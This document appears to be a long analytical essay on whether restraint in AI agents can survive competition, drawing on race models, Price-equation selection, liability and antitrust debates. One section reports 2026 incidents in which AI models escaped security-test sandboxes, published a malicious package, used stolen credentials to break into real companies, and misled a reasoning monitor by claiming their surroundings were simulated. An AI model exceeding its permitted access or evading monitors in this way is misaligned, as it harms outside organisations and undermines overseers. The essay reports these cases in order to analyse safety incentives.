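In the model by Alexiou and Cooney, restraint survives contests between groups only if constrained groups are more likely to win them. If a limit makes a state more likely to lose a war, military competition selects against that limit, however much trading partners like it.

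Whether the limits on Claude have this effect depends on facts that neither side has shown publicly. Amodei argued that a model that chooses targets badly endangers the army that uses it, so an army might fight better without it. The department feared that a supplier could make its agents fail during an operation. Governments at war are likely to worry more about the second danger. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, it described the financial risk to one company as "relatively contained" and was unwilling to manage military procurement during an active conflict.

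One reply to these doubts is that states can gain or lose trade, technology and computing power without ceasing to exist, as alliances, market access and export controls shift these between them. Suppose a country's rules cost its developers 1% of their sales, and foreign buyers account for 20% of those sales. The developers recover the loss if foreign buyers purchase 5% more because they trust the country's agents.

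Such rewards favour restraint only if they depend on it. Market access can depend on it directly, as when the EU excludes products that break its rules. An alliance could share data only with members whose agents accept certain limits, but one led by a government that insists on "all lawful uses" would reward the opposite. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, which can reduce China's share of computing power. Those controls depend on the buyer's country, not on the limits its agents accept. They would raise the constrained share only if the countries that keep access to chips also had more constrained agents.

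## Judging whether accidents and catastrophes punish the right group

Restraint that loses a developer customers or contracts could still spread if a serious accident drove out the rivals that ignored the danger and left the market to careful developers. This depends on who bears the loss, because an accident changes the share of constrained agents only if it destroys a larger fraction of one group's agents than of another's.

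### Three ways a loss can fall

Suppose developer C has 100 constrained agents and developer U has 100 unconstrained ones. In an ordinary year, C grows by 10% and U by 30%. Each developer's agents are all alike, so any selection is between groups. For two such groups of equal size, the between-group covariance is a quarter of the difference between their growth factors. At the end of the year, U's agents cause an accident.

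| Result | C's agents | U's agents | Covariance | Average fitness | Constrained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No accident | 110 | 130 | −0.05 | 1.2 | 45.8% |
| U loses half | 110 | 65 | +0.1125 | 0.875 | 62.9% |
| Both lose half | 55 | 65 | −0.025 | 0.6 | 45.8% |
| Both lose everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

If the loss from U's carelessness falls on U alone, the covariance becomes positive and restraint spreads. If both developers lose half their agents, the covariance moves closer to zero, but this is not a gain for restraint. Average fitness has also halved, so the constrained share ends exactly where it would have been without the accident.

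*Safety and performance with competing managers* describes a small game with the same feature. Two safe firms earn 1 each. A risky action triples a firm's payoff but brings a 50% chance that both firms get nothing. If only one firm takes the risk, its expected payoff is 1.5 and its safe rival's is 0.5. The danger halves both payoffs, so the risky firm still expects three times as much as its rival. Each firm does better by taking the risk whatever the other does, so both take it and expect only 0.75 each. In the collective-risk games between language models, players at the same table shared losses in a similar way.

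If a catastrophe leaves everyone with nothing, both sides of the Price equation are zero, and no agents remain, restrained or not. The worst catastrophes therefore cannot select for restraint, even though they are the strongest reason for it. The absence of such a catastrophe so far is also poor evidence of safety, since nobody would have survived to record one.

Many real losses fall between these cases. If C lost 30% of its agents in the accident, U would have to lose about 41% for the constrained share to hold steady over the year. If each developer lost 50 agents, the constrained share would fall to 42.9%, because C is smaller and would lose a larger fraction of its agents.

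### Why firms race when a disaster would hurt them all

Fear of a shared disaster might restrain developers even though selection does not. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much it would restrain them. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

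Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, and that all have chosen safety level s. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se. But if it wins, which happens one time in n, it faces an extra risk of ε. The gain and the cost balance when

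s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if μ is at least en. Extra rivals lower safety because a team suffers from its own carelessness only when it wins, and it now wins less often. A higher μ raises safety, since capability then matters more than cutting corners.

The model's formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
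|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information increases the risk because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to cut corners. Adding teams doesn't always increase the risk. When μ is 4, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

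*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reaches a different conclusion about numbers. In its model, each firm chooses how far to relax the limits on its technology. A catastrophe occurs if any firm passes an unknown threshold, so the risk depends only on the most reckless firm. If there is no catastrophe, a firm's chance of winning the prize is proportional to x^α, where x is how far it has relaxed its limits and α is how strongly an advantage decides the contest.

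If one firm has relaxed its limits more than the others, any other firm can relax its own to the same level without adding to the risk, and will win more often if it does. All firms therefore end up equally reckless. If they have all dropped every limit, a firm that restored its own would lose ground without making anyone safer, itself included. So complete recklessness is always an equilibrium, meaning that no firm gains by changing its choice alone, however bad the catastrophe would be.

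Firms may also settle on a lower level of recklessness, but only if none of them would gain by being more reckless than the others. This depends on the firm that values winning most. In Polborn's example, the gain from winning is a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe. With two firms, the safest equilibrium has a 6.7% risk of catastrophe if α is 3, and 42% if α is 30. With five firms, the risks are about 4.7% and 38%. Polborn's formula gives lower figures for five firms, 4.5% and 32%, because it rules out gains only from small increases in recklessness, and a firm with four equal rivals can gain more from a large one.

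The two models give different results for how the number of competitors affects safety because they differ on who can cause the disaster. Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner can, so a developer's expected loss from its own carelessness shrinks as rivals multiply. Polborn assumes that any firm can, so that loss stays large while the gain from a slight advantage shrinks. The first assumption suits a race to a single decisive system, and the second suits a market where many developers run powerful agents at once. In both models a disaster harms careful and careless developers alike, so it can't change their relative shares.

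### A race in which developers copy whoever does well

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) added selection to the race. In its simulations, 100 developers race in pairs and tend to copy strategies that earn more. Some always take precautions, some never do, and some start safely, then copy their rival's last move. A developer that skips precautions works s times as fast but risks a disaster that wipes out its own earnings.

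When the goal is near, the final prize matters far more than anything earned on the way. Suppose unsafe developers work s = 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, and measure earnings per unit of time, before allowing for disasters. Two safe developers split the prize and earn 0.5 each. Two unsafe ones also split it but finish sooner, so they earn 0.75 each. An unsafe developer racing a safe one takes the whole prize and earns 1.5, while the safe one gets nothing. A developer that meets both types equally often therefore averages 0.25 if it is safe and 1.125 if it is unsafe. Once the risk of disaster is above 33% (in general, 1 − 1/s), developers would earn more if all were safe, but unsafe development still spreads unless the risk is above 78% (in general, 1 − 1/(3s)).

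| Risk of disaster, with s = 1.5 | What spreads | What would earn developers more if all did it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe development | Unsafe development |
| 33% to 78% | Unsafe development | Safe development |
| Above 78% | Safe development | Safe development |

With five developers in each race, the upper boundary rises to 94%, because one unsafe developer can beat all the safe ones. Han and colleagues warn that regulation would do harm in the lowest range. They consider only the developers' earnings, so harm to other people could still justify regulation there.

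When the goal is distant, developers depend on what they earn along the way, and precautions spread more easily. In this version of the model, with the paper's standard values and no chance of detecting unsafe work, developers that copy their rival's last move have the advantage over unsafe ones if the risk of disaster is above 25%. That threshold rises to 50% if a disaster also wipes out the rival's earnings. For developers that are always safe, sharing the loss in this way raises the threshold from 64% to 74%.

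When the goal is near, sharing the loss makes almost no difference in the model, because a safe developer that has lost the race has almost nothing left to lose. This is artificial, since a real developer would still have staff, customers and other products to lose.

The model also overstates how much developers learn from disasters, because its developers compare average earnings that already account for the risk. Real firms copy what they have seen succeed. If a careless strategy fails one time in 50, most of its imitators will have seen only successes.

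### Cruise and Three Mile Island

Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors controlled, bore most of the loss from an accident in October 2023. A human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres while pulling over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, partly because it said the company had misrepresented safety information. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Cruise's main rival, Waymo, kept its permits and grew from about 10,000 paid rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025.

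The loss stayed with Cruise because everyone knew whose car it was and California licenses each operator separately. It is less certain that Waymo won because it was more careful. General Motors also blamed the cost of the business and growing competition. A careful operator could also have hit a pedestrian thrown in front of its car. The clearest penalty for a lack of restraint was for what Cruise had told the regulator.

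Waymo also benefited from having few other large rivals. Suppose a market has ten equal developers, nine of them careless. If an accident causes one careless developer to fail and its customers spread evenly over the rest, the careful developer's share rises only from 10% to 11.1%. The other careless developers gain eight-ninths of those customers, even though the accident punished the right firm.

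The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979 imposed costs well beyond the plant's owner. The owner lost a nearly new reactor and came close to bankruptcy. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission paused new operating licences and required changes at plants across the country, and utilities cancelled dozens of planned reactors over the next few years. Orders had already been falling as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly, so the accident explains only part of the decline. Still, utilities with good safety records bore many of the same costs as those with poor ones.

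Before the end of 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and uses pressure from other operators to improve the weak ones. Careful companies had a reason to police careless ones because they had shared the loss. The improvement came through transmission rather than selection, since weak plants adopted better practices instead of being driven out by better-run competitors.

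AI developers would find it harder to do the same. Most American utilities were regional monopolies in 1979, so none of them gained customers when another's reactor failed. An AI developer that helps a careless rival improve strengthens a competitor.

### The break-ins during security tests in 2026

In 2026 several developers admitted that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. OpenAI was the first, on 21 July. Its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's servers, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Chan's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three break-ins by its own models. Meta reported one in August (Claims Journal, *Meta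 AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing*, 2026). Google confirmed in September that its Gemini models had entered three companies' servers in May.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January. In all four, the model had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. The model's instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack.

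Politicians treated the developers differently. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records in AI agent hacking*). In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI and said it was reckless to have continued testing after the company detected the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). A Democratic senator, Chris Van Hollen, asked OpenAI to let federal cybersecurity agencies assess its models' risks. By then Anthropic and Meta had disclosed their own incidents.

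Continuing a test after a warning shows less care, so the investigation is some evidence that carelessness attracts attention. But OpenAI may also have drawn attention because it was the first to disclose and because its models had escaped from a sealed environment. An inquiry is also a much milder consequence than losing a permit. The most severe response, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders announced in September, would pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. As ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) describes it, the pause would apply to careful and careless developers alike.

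Penalties that follow disclosure can also fall on the wrong developer. After its first review, Anthropic widened its search for incidents to about 481 million transcripts. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google learned of its incidents at the end of July but felt they did not require public disclosure. It confirmed them only after a newspaper report. If customers and officials judge developers by the number of known incidents, selection favours developers that don't look for incidents.

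The incidents also gave customers little basis for choosing a careful developer. Google had been one of the only AI labs without a disclosed lapse, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). Once it had one too, customers could see little difference between the main suppliers.

Outside contractors made the comparison harder still. A single partner had built all four tests that went wrong at Anthropic. Kerns (2026) reports in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that the security firm Irregular created Google's test. Irregular also helped Anthropic with its review. A contractor's error is weak evidence of how careful its client is. To find out whether customers penalised carelessness anyway, an analyst could compare contract renewals before and after each disclosure, separating developers whose models escaped from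 those whose contractors had connected them by mistake.

### Disasters that come too late

An accident can punish the right group but happen too late to preserve restraint. Suppose C keeps growing by 10% a year and U by 30%, until a disaster destroys 90% of U's agents and none of C's.

| Years before the disaster | Constrained share just before | Constrained share just after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30.3% | 81.3% |
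| 10 | 15.8% | 65.3% |
| 15 | 7.5% | 44.9% |
| 20 | 3.4% | 26.1% |

If a disaster this large takes 14 years or more to happen, it still leaves restraint less common than it was at the start. If the chance of disaster is 5% a year, there is about an even chance that it will take that long. C may also close before then, since a developer with a few per cent of the market may be unable to pay for its next model. In that case, U's disaster makes room for new developers, but no constrained agents remain to fill it.

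The race models mostly leave out this problem. In *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*, an earlier version of their work, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) assumed that a disaster could happen only at the end of the race and left smaller, earlier disasters for later study.

Smaller accidents could have an effect sooner, but it would take a great many of them to cancel U's faster growth, enough to remove about 15% of its agents every year. A small accident is more likely to help as a warning that persuades a developer to change. After its incidents, Anthropic added a misconfigured security exercise to its pre-release tests, improved its monitoring and set requirements for outside partners.

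It is too early to say how much such changes achieve. In a simulated version of one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic suspects that updated training caused at least part of the improvement, but the tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence had already been declining across its models. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the exercise was a simulation, so their behaviour on real systems could differ.

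An incident can serve as a warning only if somebody notices it. Anthropic did not find its January incident until August, and two of the organisations that Claude entered had not detected the intrusion themselves. Anthropic also tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated claims that its surroundings were simulated led the monitor to the same conclusion.

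The warning must also share a cause with the disaster it is supposed to prevent. A developer that responds to these break-ins only by disconnecting its tests from the internet has fixed the configuration error, but its next model may be just as reckless when a customer gives it internet access on purpose.

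## Changing which level of selection dominates

People who want restraint to spread can try to change any of the three quantities in the rule bF > c. When jurisdictions A and B had constrained shares of 60% and 40%, b was 1, c was 0.2 and F was 0.04, and restraint declined. Reversing that with a single change would require c below 0.04, b above 5, or F above 0.2 (shares of roughly 73% and 27%). Smaller changes are enough in combination. For example, restraint would spread if c halved, b doubled and the shares moved to 62% and 38%.

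| Quantity | Remedies | How they work | How they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private cost c | Common minimum rules, penalties for breaking them | Unconstrained rivals lose their advantage | Some rivals are out of reach, or nobody enforces the rule |
| Group benefit b | Liability, insurance, purchasing standards | Firms with constrained agents grow faster | Firms can't pay for the worst harm, or buyers want fewer limits |
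| Group separation F | Secure weights, limits on copying, certified networks | Constrained agents mostly benefit one another | Fakers get in, or the groups turn on outsiders |

### Common rules and the private cost

A developer loses market share by accepting a limit only if some of its rivals do without it. A law that binds all of them therefore lowers c, and two figures from Anthropic give a rough idea of the difference this makes. In November 2026 the company promised that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model in research on improving future ones. This pause slightly slows recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better AI models. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei proposed a pause of 60 to 90 days for a law that applied to every frontier developer.

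Suppose a developer that waits loses ground only to competitors that do not, and in proportion to the length of the wait. Anthropic would then lose less ground from a legally required wait of 60 days than from a voluntary wait of 14 if developers outside the law account for less than 23% of the competition it faces. For 90 days, the limit is about 16%. Anthropic called its 14 days an experiment and a first small step, so it might accept a longer wait on its own. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer hopelessly inadequate.

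A national rule doesn't cover foreign developers. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. A short delay fits within the lead, so a national law can reduce the competitive disadvantage of modest restraint more easily than that of the long slowdown Lifland wants.

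### Why developers struggle to agree among themselves

Developers could try to set a common limit without waiting for a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive proposed that developers in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Some of this coordination might violate antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict competition, so Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies did not need to wait for a waiver.

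Six days after the essay appeared, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok. They argue that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported Amodei's proposals, and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down alone or asking Congress for rules. Under their reading of the law, a developer may accept the competitive disadvantage of restraint but may not agree with its rivals to remove that disadvantage. The suit also cites a statement signed in July by senior staff at several labs, which acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

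The request for a waiver had some support in Congress, where senators tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

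Lawyers disagree about how much antitrust law hinders joint safety work. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on security risks. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies can already do more of this work together than the debate suggests. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities needs special protection, or whether existing law can handle it, perhaps with clearer guidance from regulators.

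Guidance would probably be enough for sharing test methods or incident reports, where the main obstacle is uncertainty. It would do less for an agreement to delay products, because antitrust law exists to prevent conduct like holding back output. A law requiring the delay avoids this problem, since developers can obey it without making an agreement with one another.

The White House accord on AI safety practices, which six companies signed on 29 September, is a weaker substitute. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, describe it as voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as an invitation to press ahead and self-police. A signatory that breaks its promise risks embarrassment but no fine, so the accord can lower c only slightly.

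### Whether a rule protects constraint or incumbents

Officials who speak of moats suspect that large developers want rules to keep out small competitors. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that no generic drug could enter the market. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei replied that the effect of regulation depends on its content.

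He is right about that, and we can separate the two effects by comparing different pairs of developers. Suppose every developer must pay $50 million for an audit. That is 0.1% of revenue for a developer that earns $50 billion and 10% for one that earns $500 million. If a bad result has no consequences, the rule favours large developers but not constrained ones. It would even lower the share of constrained developers if small developers were more likely to be constrained. A rule protects constraint only when it costs an unconstrained developer more than it costs a constrained developer of the same size.

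A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, and that Politico published on 16 October 2026, can be judged in the same way. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could have a model suspended, and it would first have to persuade a federal court. Independent evaluators would check developers' models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the result.

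Safety advocates preferred the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, to Anthropic's draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that evaluators under the draft could certify themselves, and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft would require the court to weigh the harm of blocking a model but mentions no duty to weigh the harm of leaving it on the market.

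If these critics are right, the draft would mainly protect developers, careful and careless alike, from the government. It would do little for constraint, because a careless developer could buy the same audit as a careful one and would seldom face a ban. It would also do little to protect incumbents from small rivals, because undemanding audits are cheap.

That protection has some value for restraint. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, a constrained developer has reason to fear officials who can act without a judge, and a regulator strong enough to punish carelessness can also punish developers for limits it dislikes. But besides requiring a judge, the draft would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The FRONTIER Act would override many of the same laws, but Anthropic's draft would also stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic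 risk.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that the wording on state laws in the company's draft bill was "not precise enough" and would change. He added that the draft left out some of what the company would like in law, in remarks quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz answers that a company circulates the bill it is asking for, so the draft shows what Anthropic would accept.

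### When regulators and developers both behave well

A rule lowers c only if somebody enforces it, and enforcement takes time and money from the regulator. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), by Han and other researchers, models this problem. Users decide whether to trust and adopt an AI system, developers decide whether to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to enforce the rules. In each of these three populations, strategies with higher payoffs become more common.

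Regulators in the model need an incentive to do their job, which can come from governments or users. If governments reward regulators that perform well, some safe development and some trust emerge, provided the system is not too risky for users. Alternatively, users can make their trust depend on how effective the regulators are, which works if enforcement is cheap enough.

Rewarding regulators for catching offenders also has a limit, because the incentive to inspect weakens as violations become rarer. Suppose a regulator spends 10 on each inspection and earns 30 for each offender it catches. Inspections are worthwhile only while more than a third of developers break the rules, so regulators inspect less once violations fall below that level, and violations return. A regulator can still benefit from a good reputation when there are no offenders left to catch, but only if users can tell a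 strict regulator from an idle one.

Buscemi and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, gave the three roles to language models. Users who adopted an unsafe system got only part of the normal benefit or suffered a loss. The language models trusted less and broke rules more often than the mathematical model predicted. Letting users base their trust on the regulator's reputation sometimes made cooperation worse. Results also varied with the language model used. The second arrangement therefore looks fragile.

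Both studies treat trust as a decision to adopt. *Trust or Check?* (2026) instead treats it as checking less often over repeated use and warns that incentives on both sides can let AI companies shift growing risks onto their users.

### Rules inside a firm

Firms face the same problem of enforcement with their own agents. Harré analyses it with a Price equation that separates people (H) from AI agents (A):

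w̄Δπ̄ = Cov(W, Π) + E[Cov(w_H, π_H)] + E[Cov(w_A, π_A)] + E[Cov(w_H, π_A)] + E[Cov(w_A, π_H)].

Here π is performance, such as accuracy or output, and w is fitness. W and Π are a group's fitness and average performance. The first term measures selection between groups. Of the next two, one is positive if better-performing people gain influence within their groups, and the other if better-performing AI agents do. Of the last two, one is positive if successful people tend to work with better-performing AI agents, and the other if widely deployed AI agents tend to work with better-performing people.

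To change these terms, Harré turns to the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who identified eight principles behind communities that manage shared resources well:

- clear boundaries around the resource and its users
- rules that suit local conditions
- a say in the rules for those who live under them
- accountable monitoring
- sanctions that grow with the offence
- quick, cheap ways to settle disputes
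- outside recognition of the right to self-government
- several nested levels of organisation

Harré expects the principles to weaken destructive competition within groups. Monitoring, for example, should tie an AI agent's deployment more closely to how well it works, and sanctions should make poor performers lose influence.

He illustrates sanctions with a prisoner's dilemma in which payoffs are years in jail. Two players serve one year each if both cooperate and two each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other serves three. Defecting shortens a player's sentence by one year whatever the other does, so c, the private cost of cooperating, is 1. The institution adds λk years to a defector's sentence, where k is the player's number of past defections and λ is the severity of the penalty. The private cost of cooperating becomes 1 − λk, and defecting lengthens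 the sentence once λk exceeds 1. If λ is 0.4, the first defection shortens the player's sentence by 1 year, the second by 0.6 and the third by 0.2, but the fourth lengthens it by 0.2.

AI agents could escape this penalty more easily than people. A firm could delete an agent after its third defection and start a copy with a clean record, saving 1.8 years each time. To prevent this, the count of defections would have to follow the firm or the developer instead of the copy. Monitoring also costs money. In Harré's model, a set of rules spreads among firms only if its benefits minus its costs are above average, so a firm that polices its agents well may still lose to one that spends nothing on policing.

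The equation has no transmission term, so it leaves out changes made when a firm retrains its agents or relaxes their rules. It also tracks performance rather than constraint, and a sales agent that deceives customers skilfully may perform very well. Replacing π with the constraint trait z would solve that problem, but the equation would still need a further term for one type replacing the other. Suppose a single group has equal numbers of people and AI agents, where every person has performance 1 and fitness 1, and every AI agent has performance 2 and fitness 3. Average performance rises from 1.5 to 1.75 as AI agents displace people, yet every term in the equation is zero.

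Harré's case studies illustrate the principles but don't test them. In one, an Amazon scheduling system complied with company policy while giving workers shifts less than eight hours apart, and Amazon eventually abandoned it. Harré interprets this as selection against rules that violate Ostrom's principles, but one abandoned system can't show that. A test would have to compare many firms that follow the principles with many that don't. His other cases include trading firms, the body that coordinates internet domain names and Maine's lobster fishers. Harré doesn't measure any term of the equation in any of his cases.

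### Liability, insurance and purchasing

Liability usually falls on a firm rather than on the agent that did the damage, so it works mainly through b. A firm whose agents are all constrained pays less in damages and can grow faster. Liability can have this effect without covering all the harm. In the earlier example, an unconstrained agent caused $20 of harm a year to its buyer and $80 to other people, and preventing that harm cost $30. The constraint becomes worth buying once courts make the buyer pay for more than an eighth of the harm to others.

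Harré mentions liability for harm from AI systems as a possible tool, along with public purchasing that favours AI which complements human workers. Similarly, a government could score bids on how constrained the AI is. But purchasing can also lower b, as it did when the Pentagon demanded "any lawful use".

Insurance replaces the risk of a rare, large loss with a regular premium. The mutual insurer of American nuclear utilities bases its premiums partly on safety ratings from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, so a careful plant saves money even in years without accidents. An insurer of AI developers could do the same if it had reliable ratings, but there are few past disasters from which to estimate the chance of another.

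Neither liability nor insurance works well when the harm exceeds what the firm is worth. A developer worth $10 billion that has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage creates an expected harm of $1 billion a year. It can lose only the $10 billion it owns, so its expected loss is $100 million a year. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, but only up to the amount the insurer can pay.

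Staff can also raise b. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He writes that rivals then become much more interested in the practice, and he calls the general effect a "race to the top". This effect would explain how a practice can spread without any developer failing. But the evidence is his own recollection, and a rival can win back recruits by adopting only the visible part of a practice. He also concedes that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

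### Keeping constrained groups distinct

Copying lowers F, so slowing it gives selection between groups more time to act. When copying replaced 10% of agents in each period, F fell from 0.36 to below 0.2 in three periods. At 2%, the same fall would take 15 periods. Securing model weights prevents thieves from taking a constrained model and retraining it without its limits. Hashim criticises most of Anthropic's draft bill but praises its security provisions. Restrictions on publishing weights would close another route for copying, but they would also shut out small developers that build on published models, which is part of the Washington Examiner's complaint.

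Limits on copying can also stop good practices from spreading. Amodei's race to the top depends on other companies adopting published safety methods. A developer can limit copying and still spread good practices by publishing how it constrains its agents while keeping the model weights secret.

Varied rules also preserve F, and Harré recommends many overlapping authorities because they can try different rules and are harder for one interest to capture. A federal law that overrides state laws removes some of that variety, which is worthwhile only if the common rule is strong enough to lower c substantially.

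A certified network would raise F by letting constrained agents deal mainly with one another. Suppose half of all agents are constrained and certified, the other half are not, and each half does 30% of its business only with its own kind and the rest with anyone. F is then 0.3, enough to sustain a constraint with b = 1 and c = 0.2. If unconstrained agents obtain false certificates until they make up a fifth of the network, F falls to 0.18, which is too low. The fakers also outgrow the honest members, as they do in a market where buyers can't check sellers' claims. Bullock fears that evaluators will compete to be undemanding, which would therefore damage a certified network as well as a law.

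Even an honest network can harm outsiders. Maine's harbor gangs defend their waters first by giving warnings, then by interfering with traps and destroying gear. The boundaries that help them conserve lobsters also bring them into conflict with outsiders. Amodei sees something similar in the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, which he describes as a "fanatically devoted collective" that sacrificed its own members for the group's success while attacking outside targets. Nobody has shown that selection between groups produced this behaviour, but such selection could reward it, because b includes only benefits to members. Stronger groups protect outsiders only if the constraint they preserve covers how their agents treat outsiders.
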